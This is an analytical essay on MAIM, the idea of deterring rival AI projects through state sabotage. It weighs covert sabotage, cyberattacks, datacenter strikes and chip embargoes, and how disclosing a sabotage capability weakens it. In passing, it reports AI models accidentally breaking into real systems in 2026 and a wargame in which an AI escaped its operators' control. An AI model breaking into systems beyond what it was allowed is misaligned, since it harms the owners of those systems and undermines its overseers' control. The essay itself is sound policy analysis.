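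The Iranian attacks of March 2026 are the best evidence of how this works in practice. Drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the UAE, and another damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and could not stop missiles. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such large buildings are hard to hide.

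Six months later, the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored only five computing services at each, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. These were cloud sites, which run other companies' websites and software. The Journal reports that AI datacenters tend to be far larger, which makes them easier targets, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

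Suppose a strike has the same 80 percent chance of success as the first cyberattack in the illustration, and halts training for 180 days. One strike would then delay the developer by 144 days on average, nine times as long as an endless series of cyberattacks would. This assumes that the developer has nowhere else to train. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and AP described the early disruption as localised and limited. A developer with spare computing elsewhere could also move, although few would have a second site as large as the one they lost.

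Iran also openly threatened an AI project in April, when its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE, a large computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, and two people confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Iran lost little by revealing that it knew the location, because the builders could not move a half-built site and Iran had already shown that its drones could reach the Gulf.

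The UAE responded slowly. Officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. By 11 September, according to Reuters' sources, they were likely to split a planned 10-square-mile campus into a network of sites around the country. They were considering air defences, underground buildings and space inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not find out how close they were to a final plan. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster, was expected to stay where it was, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

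So a developer can reduce a visible weakness, but this takes years, while a software repair takes days or weeks. If the developer divided its computing equally among ten sites, a single strike with an 80 percent chance of success would remove 8 percent of the total on average, compared with 80 percent if all of it were at one site. An attacker could still hit all ten, but it would need a much larger attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild destroyed datacenters, and that improvements in distributed training may make any one site less important.

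Chip supply is another weakness that a rival can exploit openly. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a powerful state could interrupt the fragile supply of top AI hardware for months to years. They don't show how they reached that estimate, but it is plausible because building a new supply of advanced chips takes a long time. Access to chips already gives the United States bargaining power. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American datacenters in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology.

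That was a trade, not sabotage, but it shows that a government can use this power without losing it. China's control of rare earths worked similarly, because its customers were slow to find other suppliers. A chip embargo has a different limit. It restricts a project's growth but leaves it with the chips it already has, and a developer that expects an embargo can stockpile.

Visible weaknesses will probably matter less over time. Destroying a datacenter would not erase what the developer's researchers had learned there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on large concentrations of computers. They think developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced models without big datacenters, so this kind of deterrence could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

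### Comparing the rungs

The table brings these threats together. The times are rough judgements, and a careless developer would need longer.

| Rung | What a threat would reveal | How the developer could respond | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Something the spies have learned, and so who or what might have leaked it | Cancel passwords in hours; find spies or hidden intruders in weeks or months | Whatever outsiders can see, such as the location of large sites |
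| Covert sabotage | That somebody can reach the training run, its staff or its suppliers | Restrict access in days; return to a saved state; check suppliers over months | General suspicion, and any method the developer failed to find |
| Open cyberattack | The flaw, if the attacker demonstrates it | Disconnect machines in hours; repair the flaw in days or weeks | The attacker's skill and any flaws it has not shown |
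| Strikes on datacenters | Very little, because the developer already knows about the weapons and its own sites | Add air defences over months; disperse or bury sites over years | Most of the threat to existing sites |
| Wider hostilities | Very little | Nothing the developer can do alone; its government can prepare over years | Nearly all of the threat |
| Cutting off chips (outside the ladder) | Nothing | Stockpile over months; develop other suppliers over years | Most of the threat to growth, little of the threat to installed chips |

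A government can prove in advance that it could hit a datacenter or cut off chips, because these threats depend on a project's size, location and suppliers, which the developer cannot quickly do much about. Espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks depend on a particular hidden flaw, so a government cannot safely prove that it could carry them out without helping the developer to stop them.

Sabotage that still works after being disclosed may not stop the project. A missile strike on one of ten sites might keep nearly all of its effect after disclosure (r close to 1) but leave the developer with most of its computing power.

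MAIM's ladder has states start with the threats that nobody can safely demonstrate. Following that order can reduce the total delay a state imposes on its rival. Suppose a government has a method of covert sabotage with an 80 percent chance of delaying its rival by 100 days, for an expected delay of 80 days. If it first carries out a minor attack as a warning, that attack adds 8 days of delay on average, but the developer hardens its systems and halves the chance that the major attack will work. The expected total falls to 48 days. The government has given up 32 days of expected delay for the chance that the warning will persuade its rival to stop.

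Strikes do not lose their effect in this way, because a developer that improves its computer security after a minor cyberattack meant as a warning has not protected its buildings. A state that wants to keep its strongest threat available therefore has less reason to worry about using milder attacks first, except that these may prompt the rival to start moving its project underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If both sides accepted this, covert sabotage and cyberattacks would stay usable for longer, and each side could reveal more of its sabotage capabilities without losing as much. But a developer has good reasons to protect itself against criminals, spies and its own models, and nearly all of that protection also works against saboteurs.

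Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States could harden its projects, make their progress hard for rivals to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination. It would most weaken the threats lowest on the escalation ladder. If developers blocked covert sabotage and cyberattacks, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they might, a state would have to rely on the threat of missiles, which it can show but which a rival may not believe it would use.

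## What secrecy does to the deterrence of AI projects

MAIM's escalation ladder begins with espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, most of which a careful developer can defeat once it knows how they work. The argument against relying on such attacks to deter has four steps:

1. A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes that its project will fail.
2. The rival will believe this only if it has evidence that the sabotage would work.
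3. Evidence good enough to convince the rival also helps it repair the weakness.
4. A means of sabotage that depends on secrecy therefore cannot carry the deterrent.

The argument is mostly sound, but every step needs some qualification.

A rival may be deterred even if it doesn't expect its project to fail. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, a long enough delay is as bad as failure. In the earlier illustration, a saboteur with a new flaw every 30 days stretched a 300-day project to about 409 days. A leader delayed by about 109 days would lose to a competitor 90 days behind, but not to one 180 days behind, roughly where Wildeford and Delaney placed China.

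The rival may also have a less dangerous way to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Suppose the rival values the result of a recursion at 300 and the result of slower, supervised research at 200, and either would cost 30. To make the rival abandon AI, the deterring state would have to convince it that sabotage had a 90 percent chance of working. To make the rival choose the slower method, the state would only have to convince it that sabotage of a recursion had more than a one in three chance of working. A secret capability with an 80 percent chance of working could therefore lose more than half its effectiveness through disclosure and still deter a recursion.

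This is the best case for MAIM's secret weapons, but it relies on a promise as well as a threat, because the government has to believe that nobody will sabotage the slower project. If it expects a 20 percent chance of sabotage on the slower project, the chance of sabotage needed to steer it away from a recursion rises to 47 percent. The saboteur must also be able to distinguish the two kinds of research from outside, and Delaney thinks the boundary is fuzzy because a developer can automate its research a little at a time.

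A rival that already thinks its laboratories are insecure needs less evidence to believe a sabotage threat. Its government can discover weaknesses by testing its own developers, without any signal from abroad, but it will then fix what it finds.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that repairs slow a project down. A leader that learned of a weakness would therefore have to either stay exposed or give up part of its lead. A saboteur that wanted only to delay the project might be satisfied with that, but it could cause this delay only once for each weakness.

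So the conclusion holds when secret sabotage is the only threat against a well-guarded project that a government values highly. Secret capabilities can still support a threat based on something else, such as missiles.

### Common knowledge and quiet attacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in the MAIM paper that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If China is ready to attack and the United States does not know, the Americans will race ahead. If the Americans know but China isn't sure that they do, China may attack just to show that it is ready.

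The paper also favours attacks that leave few signs. A developer that blames a failed training run on its own mistakes learns nothing about its rival's readiness. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when other communication has failed, early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But this works only if the rival recognises that it has been attacked, and recognising this is what makes it search for weaknesses.

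One way around this problem is for a state to make it widely known that it would attack a project it considered a bid for dominance, without saying how. Whether this is enough depends on how likely the target already thinks an attack is to work. For the target, the chance that sabotage will stop its project is the chance that the rival would attack multiplied by the chance that the attack would work, and the announcement raises only the chance that the rival would attack. The invented figures below apply to the earlier project worth 100, whose owner gives up if it thinks the combined chance is at least 70 percent.

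| Threat | Chance that the rival would attack | Chance that the attack would work | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed sabotage | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Sabotage after a demonstration and repairs | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Missile strike by a cautious rival | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Missile strike by a rival that fears domination | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Undisclosed sabotage fails to deter in this example even though its owner is almost certain to use it. Even if its use were certain, the combined chance that it is used and works would rise only from 27 to 30 percent. With missiles, everyone knows they would work, but few would expect a state to fire them at another nuclear power's datacenters. Delaney observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international affairs, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules. Common knowledge of a state's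 readiness to act is therefore enough when the target already believes the means would work, but it doesn't resolve the target's main doubt about a secret capability, which is whether it works.

Even signals that both sides can see can be misunderstood. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was showing restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise is not much evidence, but a small intrusion in a laboratory's network would be harder to interpret than the signals in that simulation.

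### What the critics say

Wildeford and Delaney test MAIM against seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive, and its retaliation will almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM clearly lacks the unmistakable line, the warning, the reliable attribution and the shared understanding. They are unsure whether it meets the other three conditions.

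Two of these conditions bear directly on secrecy. The first is the chance that an attack would succeed, which nobody knows because nobody has tried to stop a leading AI project this way. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state unsure of its own attack cannot threaten it credibly. This doubt is separate from the target's. A state may keep a capability secret for years while the target's systems change, and no longer be sure that it works. The second condition is mutual understanding. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, states did not think of AI in these terms.

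They also point out that the target can threaten back. If the United States might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as its generals have indicated, China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A saboteur could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role, but then it couldn't easily make its readiness to sabotage known.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make an objection that would apply even if the rival fully believed the threat. A government loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. In the earlier model, the only extra loss from carrying on is the resources spent on trying, which are small beside the value of a project that a government badly wants.

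The objection is right about covert sabotage but less so about missiles. A missile strike destroys datacenters that the government could have kept and used for other work if it had stopped racing. Suppose success is worth 300, trying costs 30, and a strike would also destroy datacenters worth 200. The target then gives up if it thinks the chance of a successful strike is more than 54 percent, compared with 90 percent for sabotage that harms only the project. Physical attacks therefore deter by punishment as well as denial, while quiet attacks on a training run deter almost entirely by denial.

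### The replies from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project when it saw an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. They argue that the state therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike or the ability to trace an attack to its source. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development.

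This addresses several of Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions, but it also turns MAIM from a policy of deterrence into one of prevention. If states will disrupt dangerous projects whenever they appear, they can succeed even if the rival never believes a threat, and secrecy helps them. Covert sabotage is well suited to prevention, but that does not make it a deterrent. Iran is also an awkward comparison, because years of sabotage and the open threat of bombing did not persuade it to stop enriching uranium.

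Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not the victim could identify the attacker. This is true of deterrence by denial, because a developer deciding whether to spend billions on a project cares much more about the chance of failure than about which country might cause it. But the developer does need to know that the risk comes from sabotage and not bad engineering. And a government that cannot identify the attacker does not know whose red line it crossed or whom to negotiate with, so MAIM would lose much of its value as a way of bargaining.

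They also deny that MAIM has to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Even if a rival raced regardless, escalating attacks would show how far other states were prepared to go and push the rival towards less risky methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival. The push towards less risky methods also comes closest to deterrence, since a rival needs much less persuasion to change its approach than to give up.

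Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at about 60 percent. The chance of all three is therefore roughly 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and they concern actual attacks. In Delaney's account, the Americans back down mostly because they fear a wider war, so even here the secret sabotage matters less than the open escalation that might follow it.

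### Pressure to strike early

If a state cannot deter with its secret capabilities, it can turn to threats that it can reveal, or it can use the secret capabilities while they still work. Turning to threats it can reveal moves it up MAIM's escalation ladder towards missile strikes, which are more dangerous to carry out and which a rival may doubt it would launch.

Suppose a deterrer would lose 100 if a rival's project succeeded and became dangerous, and it thinks the project has an even chance of being harmless. Its access to the project gives it an 80 percent chance of stopping it, and the attack itself would add a loss of 10. If it attacks now, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 20. If it waits to learn whether the project is dangerous and keeps the same access, its expected loss is 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15, so it should wait. But if the rival's repairs will cut the chance of stopping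 the project to 40 percent in the meantime, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5 × (60 + 10) = 35. The deterrer should then attack at once, despite the even chance that the project is harmless. Waiting becomes the better choice again only if the attack itself would add a loss of more than 40, for example because the rival would retaliate severely.

RAND simulated a situation like this in Cyber Surprise, an exercise it ran six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's report, the players learned that China had a new AI system that could find and repair software flaws automatically. The United States began to lose access to Chinese networks, some of it long-standing. Cyberattacks then hit American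 manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffered disruptions as a typhoon approached. The evidence pointed to Beijing but did not establish whether the Chinese state, an AI outside its operators' control or somebody else was responsible.

Many players wanted aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". The newsletter's account does not include warning Beijing about the remaining American access among the options. That fits the theory, because a warning would only have helped China finish its repairs. The players also complained that they had little reliable intelligence about the Chinese system, or about how far comparable American models had come.

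The scenario made this reaction likely, since its designers took the access away and left the players days to respond. But the reaction does point to a new danger. A rival with good enough AI may find the weakness during a general clean-up, and the owner of the capability may see the clean-up as a hostile act.

Other RAND games offer less evidence about disclosure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, including Cyber Surprise, but focuses on how governments should prepare for AI that escapes control. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether the United States or China would attack parts of the other's AI industry to slow it down. Its designers ask when competitors would take such preventive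 action, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. They don't list disclosure among their questions, but Breakwater would be a good place to study it. They could give some teams a secret means of sabotage and the option to reveal it, then count how many do.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early. They reply that any race to superintelligence would create this pressure, with or without MAIM, and that a weak AI power such as Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. They are probably right that their proposal does not create this pressure. But MAIM recommends a larger arsenal of cyberattacks, and with more capabilities that could expire, governments would more often have to decide whether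 to use one before it stops working.

### Why each side might sabotage anyway

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In its single-round model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the result less stable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude instead that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state.

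Small changes in the assumed payoffs can determine whether sabotage or restraint is the better choice. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one side sabotages, the victim gets 0. If the saboteur gets 4, sabotage is better whatever the other side does. If the saboteur gets only 2, because the victim retaliates or because racing alone risks losing control of the AI, each side does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

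Secrecy strengthens the incentive to sabotage in this game. A saboteur escapes retaliation if its victim blames bad luck, so its payoff moves back towards 4. The features that make covert attacks attractive on MAIM's ladder therefore also make an agreement not to use them harder to keep. Such an agreement would need some way to tell sabotage from accidents.

### Keeping projects vulnerable by agreement

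If each side's ability to sabotage the other is stabilising, the two could agree to preserve it. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that states should work to keep AI projects mutually vulnerable as technology changes. They might agree to keep their computing concentrated in a few places, even when they no longer needed to, and to be open about how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Delaney lists a similar policy for readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for dominance. Under it, developers would not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of their projects and cyberattacks would work better. States would then have less reason to resort to missiles.

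The obvious objection to weaker protection for model files is theft. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese efforts to copy American models. The warning concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation doesn't require breaking in, so better network security would not end it. But a government worried about losing its models this way is unlikely to accept weaker protection for the files themselves.

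A supporter of MAIM may not mind theft between the two leading powers. The commenter suggests that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the lead that the other side fears. But criminals and terrorists can also exploit a weakness left open to a rival government, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for keeping dangerous AI out of their hands.

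Secrecy also makes it hard for governments to agree to stay vulnerable to each other's sabotage. If two governments listed the flaws each promised to leave unrepaired, anyone who read the list would know where to attack. If they promised only to stay vulnerable in general, neither could check that the other had complied, except by attacking. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences avoided this problem because satellites could detect large radars and interceptor sites, but they cannot detect a software patch. Developers also patch their systems every day for ordinary reasons, and as AI takes over more of that work, keeping a project open to hackers would mean forbidding normal maintenance.

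An agreement to stay vulnerable would work better for weaknesses that everyone can see. States could protect model files as well as they liked but keep their datacenters few in number, above ground and in known places. Delaney suggests building them far from towns and critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and risk less escalation. Because the threat would be visible, states wouldn't face the problem of disclosure. But they would have to depend on missile strikes, and the agreement would last only as long as advanced AI needed large datacenters.

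### Inspection, restraint and resilience

Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to be only a first step, because they think fear of it would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise avoid. Methods such as checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect datacenters could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Inspectors can support deterrence in a way that hackers cannot, because both sides know they are there and their work doesn't depend on an unrepaired flaw. Each side would have to make sure that the other's inspectors did not bring home information about its weaknesses.

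Delaney thinks research on verification is worthwhile whatever one thinks of MAIM, because without verification each side would fear that the other was secretly building superintelligence and would be tempted to build it first. Wildeford and Delaney are less hopeful about an agreement that does not require perfect visibility or trust, which they think would be much harder to achieve than nuclear arms control.

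Some critics would drop the threat altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI. Assurance means convincing a rival that it will be safe if it holds back. An assurance gets stronger as its maker reveals more about it, so it avoids the disclosure problem that sabotage threats have. Assurances are still hard to give, and Delaney doubts that anything the United States said before gaining overwhelming power could bind it afterwards.

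*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it. It argues that the United States should aim to avoid disaster however AI develops, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and by preparing to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Resilience works even if the rival knows nothing about it. It could also reduce the pressure to strike early. In the example above, the deterrer should attack at once because it would lose 100 if the rival's project were dangerous. If preparation cut that loss to 20, the deterrer would do better to hold off, with an average loss of 10 instead of 12.

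The main dispute is whether anyone could prepare that well. If a state with the only superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, as the MAIM paper warns, no amount of resilience would be enough. Delaney gives reasons to doubt that it could. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every weapon would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. If he is right, a state that fell behind could still openly deter the worst outcomes and would have less need for secret sabotage.

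Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject restraint by agreement. They start from AI's potential to add greatly to a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. That potential would also reward a state that broke an agreement without being caught. But it makes a race more dangerous too, so it is a stronger argument against trusting an agreement without inspection than against having one.

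### What the US-China channel could carry

AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Afterwards the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement used a plainer name for the dialogue, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

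The channel could be most useful when something breaks and a government needs to know whether the cause was the other state, a criminal, or an AI system that got out of its operators' control. The players in Cyber Surprise could not answer that question. Anthropic's models broke into real systems by accident in 2026, and a similar accident across the Pacific could look like sabotage. A prompt message admitting the mistake and describing what the system had done would reveal little of military value. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) lists autonomous agents that set off crises among the dangers that neither country can manage alone.

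The two governments could also use the dialogue to say which activities they would regard as a bid for dominance. They could begin with fully automated AI research, as MAIM's proponents suggest, and adjust the definition as the technology changed. They could also give notice of very large training runs and arrange inspections. These steps could establish much of the common knowledge that MAIM calls for without either side describing its means of sabotage. That knowledge would cover limits and intentions, but not whether an attack would work.

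In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China set a modest precedent by agreeing that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The RAND paper on cooperation describes this as a foundation for talks on restraint in other uses of AI. But the agreement included no way to check compliance, and a promise not to sabotage AI projects would have the same weakness.

A denial sent through a private channel would prove little, because a saboteur would send one too. Chinese officials denied the Volt Typhoon intrusions before hinting in Geneva that China was responsible. A state can hint at a secret capability in private talks, but proving it has one could still help the other side defend against it.
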